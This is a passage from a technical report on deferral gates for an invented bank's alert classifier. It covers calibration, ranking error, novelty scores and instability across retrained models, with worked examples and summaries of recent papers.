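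Poor calibration also distorts the breakdown of deferrals by cause. The earlier alert from the new instant-payment service scored 0.96, so it passed the score gate and was counted only as a novelty deferral. With $T=2$ its score is 0.83, and both the score and novelty gates would defer it.

### Ranking errors and other sources of the shortfall

With two labels, temperature scaling changes every score but keeps the cases in the same order. At any given coverage, the classifier therefore accepts the same cases and makes the same mistakes. To do better, it needs a score that ranks right answers above wrong ones more reliably.

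Rabanser and Papernot's *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* measures how far a classifier falls short of a perfect ranking, which would accept every correct prediction before any incorrect one. If the model's accuracy with no deferral is $a$, a perfect ranking's accuracy at coverage $c$ is 100% when $c \le a$ and $a/c$ when $c > a$. The selective classification gap is this ideal accuracy minus the classifier's actual accuracy at the same coverage.

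The classifier's best answer is wrong for three of the ten alerts from the start of the report, with scores of 0.88, 0.66 and 0.55. At 70% coverage it gets one of seven wrong, while a perfect ranking would have no errors, so the gap is 14 percentage points. This is because the wrong answer at 0.88 ranks above right answers at 0.83 and 0.74. At 50% coverage there is no gap.

Rabanser and Papernot put an upper bound on the gap by adding up five sources of error. The table lists each source and how more data or a larger model could affect it.

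| Source | What it covers | More data | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label noise | Mistakes that even the best possible rule would make with these features | No, unless the data include new features or cleaner labels | No |
| Approximation error | Further mistakes because the model falls short of that rule | Only if the training set was too small | Yes |
| Ranking error | Accuracy lost because the score puts cases in the wrong order | Sometimes | Sometimes, but a different score helps more |
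| Sampling error | Chance variation from a limited test set | Yes, more test cases | No |
| Shift and incomplete training | Losses when live cases differ from training cases, or when training stops short of the best fit | Yes, if it comes from the new conditions | Not by itself |

Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of test cases, so halving it takes four times as many cases. Adding cases makes the measurement more reliable but doesn't improve the classifier. It is harder to determine how much of the remaining error is label noise, and researchers dispute whether anyone can reliably separate label noise from error that a better model would remove.

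The list is useful, but the five sources are not separate shares of the gap. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that they interact, so a larger model often reduces both approximation error and ranking error. The published formula for approximation error also has a problem in the two-label case. Suppose every case has a 30% chance of being positive and the model always answers "positive". Its accuracy is 30%, so at 30% coverage the gap is 70 points. The formula gives an approximation error of zero, label noise is 30 points, and ranking error is zero because all the cases are equally likely to be right. The total, which is meant to be an upper bound, is then 30 points, less than half the actual gap.

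Defining approximation error as the best rule's accuracy minus the model's accuracy fixes this example. But label noise and approximation error then add up to the full error rate on accepted cases, so adding ranking error counts some mistakes twice.

### What the experiments found

Rabanser and Papernot measured the gap directly while changing one source at a time, so their experiments don't depend on that formula. To vary approximation error, they trained models of different sizes on an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents and on two image datasets, CIFAR-100 and StanfordCars. Models with more capacity had smaller gaps. To vary noise, they blurred the crescents into each other and, separately, picked out images that human labelers disagreed about. Accuracy at a given coverage fell as the data got noisier.

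The calibration comparison covered four methods on three sizes of image model: the top probability, the same score after temperature scaling, a training method that relabels uncertain examples, and the average of five independently trained networks. Temperature scaling consistently reduced calibration error but left the gap largely unchanged. Relabeling helped slightly, and averaging five networks reduced the gap most.

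Temperature scaling can change how cases rank by confidence when there are three or more labels. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with logits of (−2, −3, −3) for one case and (0, −0.1, −3) for another. The first case scores higher at $T=1$ (0.576 against 0.512), but the second scores higher at $T=3$ (0.428 against 0.411). They argue that such swaps are rare, which fits the small effect they found in their experiments.

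The experiments also tested shift by distorting the crescents, corrupting images, and using cancer-detection images from a hospital system absent from the training data. The gap grew as the shift became more severe. Confidence scores are therefore least useful when conditions have changed, which is a good reason not to rely on a confidence threshold to detect novelty.

A smaller test on language models had similar results. Moving from the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 to the 12-billion-parameter version raised accuracy on the MMLU exam questions from 59.6% to 74.5% and cut the gap, averaged over all coverage levels, from 0.107 to 0.082. For the smaller model, the average gap was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. The difference between these quarters may not be due to label noise alone, because the researchers sorted questions by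 how well people and language models agreed, so a question with a clear answer can end up in the noisiest quarter just because models find it hard.

One of their diagnostics would suit the invented bank. They trained a small second model to predict mistakes from the classifier's internal features. If it predicts them better than the confidence score does, the features contain information that the score doesn't capture, and a better ranking is possible. On CIFAR-100, the second model had a clear advantage over the ordinary and temperature-scaled scores, but almost none over the average of five networks.

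### Confidence that doesn't follow the error rate

A score can rank cases fairly well overall and still be much too high for one kind of answer. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 AI agents on 750 clinical audit cases. An agent reads a patient's record, answers a question such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and states its confidence as a percentage. It can answer yes or no, or say that the data are insufficient or the case is medically ambiguous. These are the pooled results on the 375 cases that the researchers held back for testing:

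| Agent's verdict | Share correct | Mean stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.856 | 0.894 |
| No | 0.657 | 0.891 |
| Indeterminate, lack of data | 0.544 | 0.839 |
| Indeterminate, medically ambiguous | 0.336 | 0.797 |

Accuracy falls by 52 points from top to bottom, while confidence falls by less than 10. "Yes" and "no" have almost the same mean confidence, but "no" is wrong more than twice as often.

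Chatrath and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a single threshold for all verdicts loses no information that class-specific thresholds would keep. They base this on the finding that confidence still ranks cases within each verdict. For example, a correct "no" has a 61% chance of scoring higher than an incorrect one. This shows that the score helps predict correctness within a verdict, but the case for class-specific thresholds depends on whether verdicts with the same score differ in how likely they are to be correct. The difference between "yes" and "no" strongly suggests that they do.

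Another result from Chatrath and colleagues counts against the conclusion. They tried a rule that sends every indeterminate verdict to a person and applies a confidence threshold to the rest. They expected it to waste reviewers' time, but across 496 combinations of agent and reliability target it sent an average of 48.9% of cases to review, compared with 53.0% for the confidence threshold alone. The rule needed more review in 206 of the combinations, and it would stop working well if indeterminate verdicts became more reliable. They write that using both signals would beat using either one, but they did not test separate thresholds for each verdict, so how much review those would save is unknown.

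Good overall calibration can hide this problem. Suppose 1,000 of the invented bank's alerts score about 0.92. The best answer is "harmless" for 900 of them, and 855 of those answers are right. It is "suspicious" for the other 100, and 65 of those are right. In total, 920 answers are right, which matches the score. But the "harmless" answers are right 95% of the time and the "suspicious" ones only 65%, so with $d=0.1$ the classifier should decide the first group and defer the second. The bank should check calibration separately for each answer.

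### Scores with few distinct values

Some of the 16 agents stated only a handful of confidence levels. A threshold can't separate cases with the same score, so a small change in the target can produce a large jump in reviews. Gemini-3.1-Pro used five values on the cases used to set thresholds. It sent 33.6% of test cases to review to reach a reliability target of 71%, and all of them for a target of 76%. Claude Opus 5, with about 25 values, went from 0.8% to 22.4%. Reliability here covers agents and reviewers together, and Chatrath and colleagues assumed rather than measured that reviewers get 90% of their cases right.

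Coarse confidence scores can also cancel the benefit of a better ranking. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones better. Yet meeting the 76% target required reviewing 61.9% of Qwen's answers, against 33.9% of MiniMax's, because the nearest threshold available for Qwen was much stricter than necessary.

The same thing can happen after recalibration. Histogram binning replaces all the scores in a range with one value, which creates large ties, and Rabanser and Papernot advise against it for selective classification. If 2,000 of the invented bank's alerts score exactly 0.90, raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.91 adds 2,000 deferrals. Reporting the size of the largest group of tied scores next to the monthly count would make such a jump easy to explain.

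### Confident answers on conflicting evidence

A low-confidence gate can also miss plainly ambiguous cases. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) studied language models that judge whether a set of evidence supports a factual claim, refutes it, is conflicting, or is insufficient. For the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, the evidence included a general refutation for healthy people and a qualification about prolonged N-95 use by patients with lung disease. A panel of three models answered "refutes" with a mean confidence of 0.96.

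The panel picked a side on 18.7% of the 150 claims that a fact-checking benchmark labels as conflicting. Four individual models did so on 21.3% to 48.0% of them, even though their instructions described the conflicting label in detail and showed three examples. Models also picked a side at similar rates when the correct label was insufficient evidence.

In a separate session, Xu asked the models whether the evidence was materially two-sided. Two of them identified the conflict in about two-thirds of the claims where they had wrongly picked a side. Confidence thresholds and several other remedies each left a substantial share of the errors uncorrected.

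The exact rates depend on the benchmark's labels. Its annotators agreed reasonably well overall, but nobody has reported how well they agreed on the conflicting label, and Xu didn't complete an independent check. The mask example still shows the risk for a deferral log. If the invented café owner's alert had scored 0.96 instead of 0.58, the gate would have let it through even though it was just as ambiguous. A system that weighs written evidence therefore needs a separate check for conflict.

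### Reducing low-confidence deferrals or hiding them

A drop in low-confidence deferrals is a real improvement when the classifier has become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. A new feature, such as the café's past card takings, might separate honest owners from the others. A larger model can help if the current one is too simple. Averaging several models, or training a second model to predict mistakes, can also help by better ranking cases by how likely the classifier is to be right. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) proposes an option that takes less compute, which is to combine predictions saved at different points in a single training run.

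The count also falls if someone lowers the threshold or sharpens the scores by using a $T$ below 1. With $T=0.5$, a score of 0.82 becomes 0.95. Neither change improves the model's answers. They can be justified if the cost of a referral has risen or the old scores were too low, but otherwise the model makes mistakes automatically on cases it would have deferred. Someone can also raise the count deliberately. Rabanser shows that a model's uncertainty can be manipulated to deny people service while its accuracy stays high, and suggests calibration audits as part of the defense.

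Chow's rule provides a test for any change that lowers the count. Suppose a new version of the invented bank's classifier cuts low-confidence deferrals from 1,200 a month to 800 by deciding 400 alerts that used to go to analysts. With $d=0.1$, a referral is one tenth as bad as a wrong automatic decision, so the change is worth making if the new version gets fewer than 40 of the 400 wrong. It passes with 12 errors, but with 72 the classifier should have kept deferring many of those alerts.

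The bank has to run this test on past alerts, where it can compare the new version's answers with the analysts' decisions. Once the change is live, analysts no longer see the released alerts, so the bank would need to send them a random sample of those alerts to check whether the error rate has stayed low.

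## Measuring novelty

Confidence thresholds work worst when conditions have changed, so a team that wants to catch unfamiliar cases needs a separate score for novelty. A small linear example shows why a classifier's high confidence is weak evidence that a case is familiar.

Suppose an invented version of the bank's classifier uses only two features. The first, $x_1$, measures how large a payment is compared with the customer's usual ones, and $x_2$ measures how many payments the customer made in the past hour. In the training data, harmless alerts cluster around the point (−1, 0) and suspicious ones around (1, 0). Both groups have the same spread of $x_2$, so it doesn't help to tell them apart and the classifier gives it no weight. The probability of "harmless" is

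$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{2x_1}}$$

A typical harmless alert at (−1, 0) scores 0.88. An alert at (−6, 0) scores 0.99999 because it lies farther from the boundary at $x_1=0$, even though no training alert was near it. An alert at (−1, 9) also scores 0.88, because the formula ignores $x_2$. Both strange alerts pass the bank's minimum score of 0.80.

A neural network's last step is usually the same kind of linear formula, applied to features the network has learned. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cat-dog classifier that confidently mislabels an airplane because the airplane has some feature that separates cats from dogs.

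### Distance from the training data

The most direct remedy is to measure how far a case is from the training data. With a neural network, people usually measure this in the internal representation, the list of numbers that the network computes just before the class scores. The Mahalanobis distance compares a case with the center of each class and allows for the spread of the data in each direction:

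$$D^2(x)=\min_c\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu_c)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the representation of the case, $\mu_c$ is the average representation of training cases in class $c$, and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each feature and how the features vary together.

In the two-feature example, suppose $x_1$ has a variance of 1 within each class, $x_2$ has a variance of 4, and the two are uncorrelated. The alert at (−1, 9) differs from the harmless center by 0 in $x_1$ and 9 in $x_2$, so its squared distance from that center is 0²/1 + 9²/4 = 20.25. Its squared distance from the suspicious center is 2²/1 + 9²/4 = 24.25. $D^2$ is the smaller of the two, 20.25. An ordinary alert at (−2, 2) has a $D^2$ of 1 + 1 = 2. If the clusters are bell-shaped, about 99% of each class lies within a squared distance of 9.2 from its own center, so a threshold of 9.2 would defer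 the strange alert and pass the ordinary one.

This works because the calculation used both features. If the internal representation had kept only $x_1$, which is all the classifier needs, the alert at (−1, 9) would have been at distance zero from the harmless center. Li and colleagues showed this in a real network by training it on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks and then showing it dogs. Training had not required the features that distinguish a dog from a cat, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUC of only 0.537. AUC is the chance that the score ranks a random novel case as stranger than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

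One variant measures the distance to the closest training examples, which suits classes that don't form a single round cluster. Another uses cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two representations and so ignores their length.

### Density, energy and conformal p-values

A density model estimates how common inputs like the current one are, and the gate defers cases where the density is low. A one-class model serves a similar purpose but learns only what one kind of data normally looks like. Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, fitted one to harmless web requests. It models the usual length and character mix of the value in each named field, and scores a request by its strangest field. Density models can also miss novel inputs. Li and colleagues point to earlier findings that generative models, which learn the distribution of the inputs,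 can give outliers a higher likelihood than familiar data.

The energy score needs only the classifier's logits $v_k$:

$$E(x)=\log\sum_k e^{v_k(x)}$$

With this sign, a high energy means the case looks familiar. Logits of 8 and 1 give a top probability of 0.999, and so do logits of 0 and −7, but the energy is about 8 in the first case and about 0 in the second. Energy therefore reflects the overall size of the logits, which the probabilities do not. This does not always help detect novelty. If the two-feature classifier has logits of $-x_1$ and $x_1$, the typical alert at (−1, 0) has an energy of 1.13 and the remote one at (−6, 0) has an energy of 6, so the remote alert looks more familiar.

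A conformal p-value turns any of these scores into a rank. The bank sets aside $n$ familiar alerts that it didn't use for training and computes a strangeness score $D_i$ for each. A new alert with score $D$ gets

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i: D_i\ge D\}}{n+1}$$

If four of 999 set-aside alerts are at least as strange as the new one, $p$ is 5/1,000, or 0.005. A gate that defers when $p$ is at most 0.01 will defer no more than 1% of familiar alerts on average, if they are exchangeable with the ones set aside. With only 50 alerts set aside, $p$ can't fall below 1/51, or about 0.02, so the gate would never defer.

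| Score | Reference data | How to set the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to class centers | Training cases with labels | A high percentile of the distances of held-out familiar cases |
| Distance to nearest examples | Stored training cases, labels not needed | The same |
| Density or one-class model | Familiar cases of the kind to model | A percentile of the scores of held-out familiar cases |
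| Energy | None beyond the trained classifier | A low percentile of the energy of held-out familiar cases |
| Conformal p-value | Familiar cases kept out of training | The share of familiar cases the team is willing to defer |

All five thresholds are set using familiar cases because nobody has a representative sample of unfamiliar ones. Novel cases that get into the reference data make later ones look normal. A threshold set on familiar cases also controls only the false alarm rate, and how many novel cases it catches depends on what those cases are like. Suppose 50 of the invented bank's 10,000 alerts are novel and the threshold defers 1% of familiar alerts. Even if it catches all 50 novel alerts, it also defers about 100 familiar ones, which make up two-thirds of the novelty deferrals.

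### New classes, new conditions and damaged inputs

A large distance can mean that none of the classifier's labels fits the case. Suppose the example bank uses the labels harmless, fraud and laundering, and an alert concerns a payment that breaches sanctions. Any label the classifier assigns will be wrong, even with high confidence, and training it on more examples of the existing labels won't help. The bank has to add a label or leave such alerts to analysts.

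Alerts from the instant-payment service launched last month are different because the old labels still fit. The classifier may be right about most of them. The bank should have analysts label a sample to find out, and then either retrain the classifier on the new data or set the gate to treat this kind of alert as familiar.

A failed file transfer leaves a third alert with blank country fields and a truncated amount. The payment itself may be ordinary. The right response is to fetch the record again. Adding the broken version to the training set would teach the classifier little about payments.

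A distance score doesn't separate these situations. Simple checks for blank fields and impossible values can catch much of the damaged data before any score is computed. An analyst who opens the case can record whether an existing label fits.

In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) tested how poorly a score can distinguish new conditions from a new class. RVL-CDIP contains 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, in 16 categories such as letter, invoice and resume. For 13 models trained on it, they measured how well two scores, the top probability and the energy, separated familiar documents from 2,915 pages that belong to none of the categories. When the familiar documents came from the same tobacco archive, the AUC ranged from 0.81 to 0.96.

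They then replaced the archive pages with 1,002 pages in the same categories from other sources. The AUC of the five convolutional networks, which use only the page image, fell to between 0.59 and 0.67. The AUC of three models that don't use the page image changed by at most 0.03. Larson and Leach conclude that the image models had been recognizing the look of an old scan, which fits these results well. A test that takes its familiar cases from the original source would not have revealed this problem.

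None of the 13 was good enough to rely on. With a threshold that kept 95% of the new-source pages, the best one accepted 59.5% of the out-of-scope pages. Roughly a tenth of the archive's labels were wrong, and retraining with corrected labels raised the image models' AUC on new-source pages by 0.08 to 0.10, but the AUC stayed below 0.79.

In the same work, Larson and Leach showed that transcription quality can affect accuracy. They trained and tested identical models on text that two programs had transcribed from the same scanned pages. Accuracy was 4.1 to 8.3 points higher with one program's text than with the other's. A bank that sees a burst of strange scanned documents should check its transcription software before commissioning new labels.

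A novelty gate can't detect changes that leave the inputs the same. Lundström and Lindvall (2022), in *Mapping the Landscape of Care Providers’ Quality Assurance Approaches for AI*, list new scanner software, a different patient population and revised clinical practice as sources of drift in medical imaging. They note that drift can change only how the inputs should be interpreted. If a new law made a common type of payment reportable, the invented bank's alerts would look exactly as before, but the old answers would be wrong.

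### Attacks from an unseen family

Web security is a harder test because the new cases are hostile. Kisielewicz and colleagues studied a fast model that dismisses most web requests as harmless and escalates the rest for closer examination, much as a classifier defers to a human. They left one of seven attack families at a time out of the data used to train the model, recalibrate it and set its thresholds, and allowed it to escalate 5% of harmless traffic.

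The weakest results came from path traversal, in which an attacker alters a file path to reach files that the site doesn't mean to expose. ModernBERT, a small language model, was trained ten times without examples of this attack. Depending on the run, it gave 37% to 60% of path traversal attacks a probability below 0.05 of being an attack, and it escalated 50% to 81% of them. When the training data included path traversal, the model escalated nearly all of the same requests, so the misses come from the gap in the training data. The wide range between runs is a form of instability.

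Adding a novelty score helped a little. In the run that escalated 81% of path traversal attacks, letting the Mahalanobis distance share the 5% budget with the attack probability raised that figure to 87%. No other attack family's rate changed by more than 4 percentage points. Exploits that resemble ordinary use of a site are hard to catch by novelty alone. The one-class model, trained without any attacks, escalated 46% to 94% of each family but only 11% of 423 recent exploits.

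They also tried a conformal rule that used the attack probability and was set to close at most 5% of attacks. It stayed within that limit on known families but closed 65% of path traversal attacks when that family was hidden. The guarantee doesn't cover unseen families because it requires attacks to be exchangeable with the calibration attacks.

Two commercial models, Jev and Clef, escalated at least 97.6% of every attack family without local training. Their makers haven't disclosed the training data, which may include these public attacks. Jev also escalated 37% of "benign twins", exploit requests in which the researchers had replaced the attack with a legitimate value. A model can therefore catch many new attacks partly because it reacts to requests with an unusual shape. A bank could check for this by testing its classifier on harmless alerts in an unusual format.

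### Whether distance predicts error

Novelty is a reason to doubt an answer, but the answer may still be right. In *What's on My Network?*, Mahmood, Peddinti and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to name the maker of a device on a home or office network from traces such as its address and the sites it contacts. The test devices included 132 from makers absent from the training data, and the model named the maker correctly for 118 of them. A classifier with fixed labels would have got all 132 wrong, but this model writes out a name instead of choosing from a list, and many of the companies probably appeared in its pretraining data.

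They also tested a novelty gate based on the cosine distance between each device's representation and the center of the maker that the model had named. The threshold was about 0.13, one standard deviation above the average distance for correct answers (0.054). The gate kept 84.76% of devices, and accuracy on those was 0.44 points higher than without the gate. Confident mistakes, meaning wrong answers below the threshold, made up 2.86% of all devices.

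This gain is too small to support Mahmood and colleagues' conclusion that large distances reliably pick out uncertain answers. The percentages exactly fit a test set of 210 devices in which 6 of the 178 kept answers and 2 of the 32 deferred answers were wrong. On that reading, 30 of the 32 deferred answers were right. If each review counts as a tenth of a mistake ($d=0.1$ in Chow's rule), the 32 reviews count as much as 3.2 mistakes and prevented two. The figures need some caution because they imply an overall accuracy of about 96%, while the paper gives 93.20% for the 245 devices that experts labeled for this purpose.

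Li and colleagues take the objection further, arguing that scores from an ordinary classifier don't measure whether a case comes from a different distribution. Distance scores measure whether the representation is unusual, and probability scores measure whether the classifier is unsure which known label to pick. Neither is the same as novelty, since a familiar case can be ambiguous and a novel one can closely resemble a known class.

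To see whether a better formula could fix this, they trained a separate model on the representations of both familiar and novel images, which isn't possible for a real gate because the novel images aren't available in advance. Even that model couldn't fully separate the harder sets of novel images from the familiar ones. Using only the most relevant directions in the representation raised the AUC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one set of novel images made detection worse on others, so nobody can choose them without knowing what kind of novelty to expect.

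The reply comes from work on selective classification with out-of-distribution inputs (SCOD), which aims to reject both novel cases and likely mistakes on familiar ones. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, point out that it does no harm to confuse a novel case with a familiar one the classifier would get wrong, since a person should see both. The harmful confusion is between right and wrong answers on familiar cases. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) adds that standard novelty detectors tend to reject familiar cases the classifier gets wrong, so a test that counts those rejections as false alarms makes a detector look worse than it is.

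This changes which score looks best. In one comparison on photographs, Xia and Bouganis found that energy beat the top probability at separating novel from familiar images. It did so by giving higher scores to familiar images that the classifier got wrong, which made it worse at the combined task. They propose keeping the top probability $p$ and adjusting it with a second score $S_2$ that tends to be lower for novel inputs, such as the overall size of the internal representation:

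$$C=-(1-p)\left(1+e^{-b(S_2-a)}\right)$$

They set $a$ three standard deviations below the average $S_2$ for familiar inputs, and $b$ to one divided by the standard deviation, so the method needs no novel examples. At the familiar average, the bracket is 1.05 and barely changes $C$. If the invented instant-payment alert, with its score of 0.96, had an $S_2$ five standard deviations below average, the bracket would be 8.39 and $C$ would be −0.34. A typical alert with a top probability of 0.68 has the same $C$, so a gate set at the equivalent of 0.80 would defer the instant-payment alert. If that alert's top probability were 0.999, its $C$ would match that of a typical alert at 0.992, and the gate would let it through. The method can therefore miss a novel alert when the classifier is nearly certain, unless $S_2$ is extremely low.

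A team that has collected live cases can drop some of these assumptions. *SCOD* (2024) describes a way to estimate the best rejection rule from labeled familiar cases and an unlabeled mix of familiar and novel ones, such as an ordinary month of alerts.

The reply is convincing for new classes, because Xia and Bouganis define a novel input as one whose true label isn't among the classifier's labels, so every answer they want to reject is wrong by definition. The reply is much less convincing for familiar classes in new conditions, where the answers may be right, as they appear to have been for 30 of the 32 deferred devices. The bank has to measure the error rate in those cases. A combined score also doesn't show why an input was deferred, so a bank that uses one should log $p$ and $S_2$ separately.

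### Labeling cases as exceptional by their past errors

If distance is a poor guide to error, an alternative is to train a second model on past mistakes, labeling the cases the classifier got badly wrong as exceptions. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) tested this on MovieLens, a public set of film ratings. Doku fitted a model that predicts ratings, labeled the 5% of training ratings with the largest errors as exceptions, and trained a second model to recognize them. The test data were later ratings, new users or new films. The second model's AUC fell from 0.70–0.71 on the training data to 0.61–0.62 on the test data, and the share of ratings with errors that large rose from 5% to 14–16%.

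Doku concludes that being an exception isn't a stable property of a case. Some of the drop may have a simpler explanation. A model's errors are usually smaller on the data used to fit it, and all three tests also changed the conditions. Either way, the labels describe the old model's failures and go out of date when the model or the conditions change.

The same experiments compared ways of choosing which predictions to withhold on the later ratings. The error below is the root-mean-square error, in rating points:

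| How the system chose what to withhold | Error with nothing withheld | Error with 25% withheld |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.027 | 1.028 |
| Fewest past ratings for the user or film | 1.027 | 1.035 |
| Largest predicted error | 1.027 | 1.016 |
| Most disagreement among five models | 1.024 | 1.001 |

The count of past ratings is a simple novelty score, and here it did worse than chance. For new users, where the problem was missing data, withholding predictions about rarely rated films steadily reduced the error, from 1.057 to 1.012. Doku therefore recommends counts when data are scarce and other signals when circumstances have changed. A score that predicts large errors still improved the later ratings somewhat, so past mistakes can help decide what to defer. But they are a poor basis for recording a deferral as novelty, because a classifier can also get familiar alerts wrong.

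## Measuring instability

A familiar alert with a high score can still get an answer that depends on chance. Suppose the invented bank trains its classifier ten times, each time on a different random resample of the same training data. For one alert, all ten models give "harmless" a probability of 0.55, so the answer is stable but the confidence is low. For a second alert, five models give "harmless" a probability of 0.95 and the other five give "suspicious" 0.95. Whichever model the bank deploys will score this alert well above the minimum of 0.80, but its answer will depend on which resample it was trained on.

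The ten models' average probability of "harmless" is 0.55 for the first alert and 0.50 for the second, so a score gate on the average would defer both and log both as low confidence. To tell the causes apart, the bank has to record how many models gave each answer.

### Self-consistency

Cooper and colleagues turn those counts into a measure called self-consistency, the probability that two models from the same training process give a case the same answer. If $B$ models classify a case, $B_0$ of them choosing one label and $B_1$ the other, the estimate is

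$$SC = 1-\frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}$$

The fraction is the share of model pairs that disagree. When ten models split 7 to 3, self-consistency is 1 − 42/90, or 0.53. When 101 models split 51 to 50, it is 1 − 5,100/10,100, or 0.495, the lowest value possible for 101 models. The 7–3 split scores only slightly higher than this nearly even split, even though 70% of the models agree.

The lowest possible self-consistency score depends on the number of models (ten models that split evenly score 0.44), so a team should use the same number each month if it wants to compare months. Self-consistency doesn't use true labels, so the invented bank could calculate it for this month's alerts before an analyst looked at any of them.

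In their 2023 experiments, Cooper and colleagues trained 101 random forests on resampled versions of each dataset. On COMPAS, the reoffending data, about half of the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means that fewer than 83 of the 101 models agreed, even though each random forest is already a vote among many decision trees. Nearly a quarter scored close to 0.5. On Old Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, most people scored above 0.9, but predictions were less consistent for men than for women. On COMPAS, there was almost no difference in consistency between racial groups.

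They then built an ensemble that gives the majority answer only if self-consistency is at least 0.75, which requires at least 87 of 101 models to agree, and otherwise abstains. On Old Adult, single random forests got 17% of cases wrong on average. The ensemble got 8% wrong among the cases it answered, and the error rate was close to 40% among those where it abstained. These figures imply that it abstained on roughly a quarter of the cases.

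A second version replaced each of the 101 models with a vote of several models before checking for agreement. The extra voting made the answers more repeatable, so this version abstained less often. It also abstained more equally between men and women, but 14% of its answers were wrong.

### A statistical test for the vote

*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) uses a significance test to decide when a vote is too close. The ensemble counts the votes for the two most popular labels and runs a two-sided binomial test, which gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if each vote were a fair coin toss. If that probability is at most 5%, the ensemble returns the more popular label, and otherwise it abstains.

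| Models | Vote | Test result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5–0 | 0.063 | Abstain |
| 10 | 9–1 | 0.021 | Answer |
| 10 | 8–2 | 0.109 | Abstain |
| 20 | 15–5 | 0.041 | Answer |
| 20 | 12–8 | 0.503 | Abstain |

An ensemble of five models always abstains, because even a unanimous vote can't reach the 5% significance level. The last row shows the unstable alert from the start of the report, which the deployed model scored at 0.86.

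The test guarantees that, on any case, the ensemble has at most a 5% chance of returning a different answer from the one that most models the training process could have produced would give. The guarantee doesn't cover which cases go to a person, since a close case can pass one ensemble's test and fail another's.

Black and colleagues retrained models on seven datasets, changing either the random starting point or removing a single training record. On German Credit, which had only 800 training records, at least two models disagreed on 57% of test cases when the starting point changed and on 26% when one record was removed. On the other six datasets, they disagreed on 4% to 10% of cases with different starting points and 3% to 6% with one record removed. Selective ensembles of ten or more models never gave conflicting answers. With 20 models and different starting points, they abstained on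 16.5% of German Credit cases and on 1.4% to 3.6% of cases in the other datasets.

The test and the self-consistency threshold can disagree when there are many models. If 101 models split 61 to 40, the test result is 0.046 and a selective ensemble answers, but self-consistency is only 0.52. The more models the bank trains, the smaller the majority needed to pass the test. Relying on the test is reasonable if the bank deploys the whole ensemble, because a second ensemble would probably reach the same majority. The test is a poor guide if the bank deploys one model, when about four in ten of the possible models would give the other answer. Cooper and colleagues similarly argue that Black's method doesn't address the arbitrariness they measure.

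Models can also give the same answer while relying on different features. On German Credit, pairs of models with similar accuracy shared, on average, fewer than two of their five most important features. If the invented bank shows analysts the reasons behind a score, retraining could change those reasons even where the answer stays the same.

### Four sources of change

Retraining is one of several ways to check whether a classifier's answer stays the same. The figures below show what each method requires for the invented bank's 10,000 monthly alerts, assuming a plausible number of repeats for each.

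| What changes | What disagreement means | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| The training run, through resampled data or a new random start | The answer depends on chance in training | 20 training runs and 200,000 predictions |
| The active parts of one network, through random dropout | The answer depends on which parts are active | One training run and 200,000 predictions, at 20 passes per alert |
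| Small details of the input | The answer depends on details that shouldn't matter | 30,000 predictions, at three versions per alert, plus making and checking the edits |
| The random choices in a language model's output | The answer depends on which words the model happened to pick | 50,000 full runs, at five per alert |

Some types of model take far more computing to retrain than others. Cooper and colleagues trained several million small models in about ten hours of computing, so a bank with a similar classifier could train 100 versions. With a large neural network, even ten versions may be too many, and the bank might instead retrain a few times a year and check a sample of alerts.

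Dropout takes less computation than retraining. It switches off a random selection of a neural network's units, and developers normally use it only during training, to stop the network from relying too heavily on any one unit. If they leave it on at prediction time, repeated passes over the same alert give different scores. But all the passes are variations on one trained network, so they can produce the same answer even when a retrained network would produce a different one.

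Editing the input and sampling repeatedly need no extra training. Edits reveal when a model's answer depends on wording or formatting. Retraining may not remove that dependence if every version of the model learns it. Repeated sampling applies to language models because they usually pick each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same question can get different answers. Each repeat takes as much computing as the original run, though running the repeats in parallel saves time.

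Instability under retraining and instability under rewording need different fixes, so a log should record the source of the change as well as the amount of disagreement.

### How well disagreement finds mistakes

An unstable answer may be correct, so an instability gate should be judged by how many mistakes it catches relative to the reviews it adds. Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026), in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, tested repeated sampling on 551 hospital cases. Their agent questions a simulated patient, orders tests and writes a diagnosis. They ran it five times per case, used a text-comparison model to score how similar the five diagnoses were, and accepted the diagnosis if the score was at least 0.90.

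The gate kept 272 cases (49.4% coverage), and 98.9% of those diagnoses were right. Only three were wrong, so the error rate is uncertain (95% Wilson interval 0.4% to 3.2%). Of the 279 deferred cases, 49 had wrong diagnoses and 230 had right ones. If each review counts as a tenth of a mistake, the reviews add the equivalent of 27.9 mistakes and catch 49, so they were worthwhile even though most confirmed the agent's diagnosis. The five runs used about five times as many tokens as one.

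Gating on the probability that the model assigned to its own diagnosis did worse, with 97.6% accuracy at 22.5% coverage. Zhang and colleagues also withheld the medical history from the simulated patient, which could then give unreliable answers. Accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2%, and consistency also fell sharply. The probability fell much less, and for pneumonia it rose while accuracy dropped.

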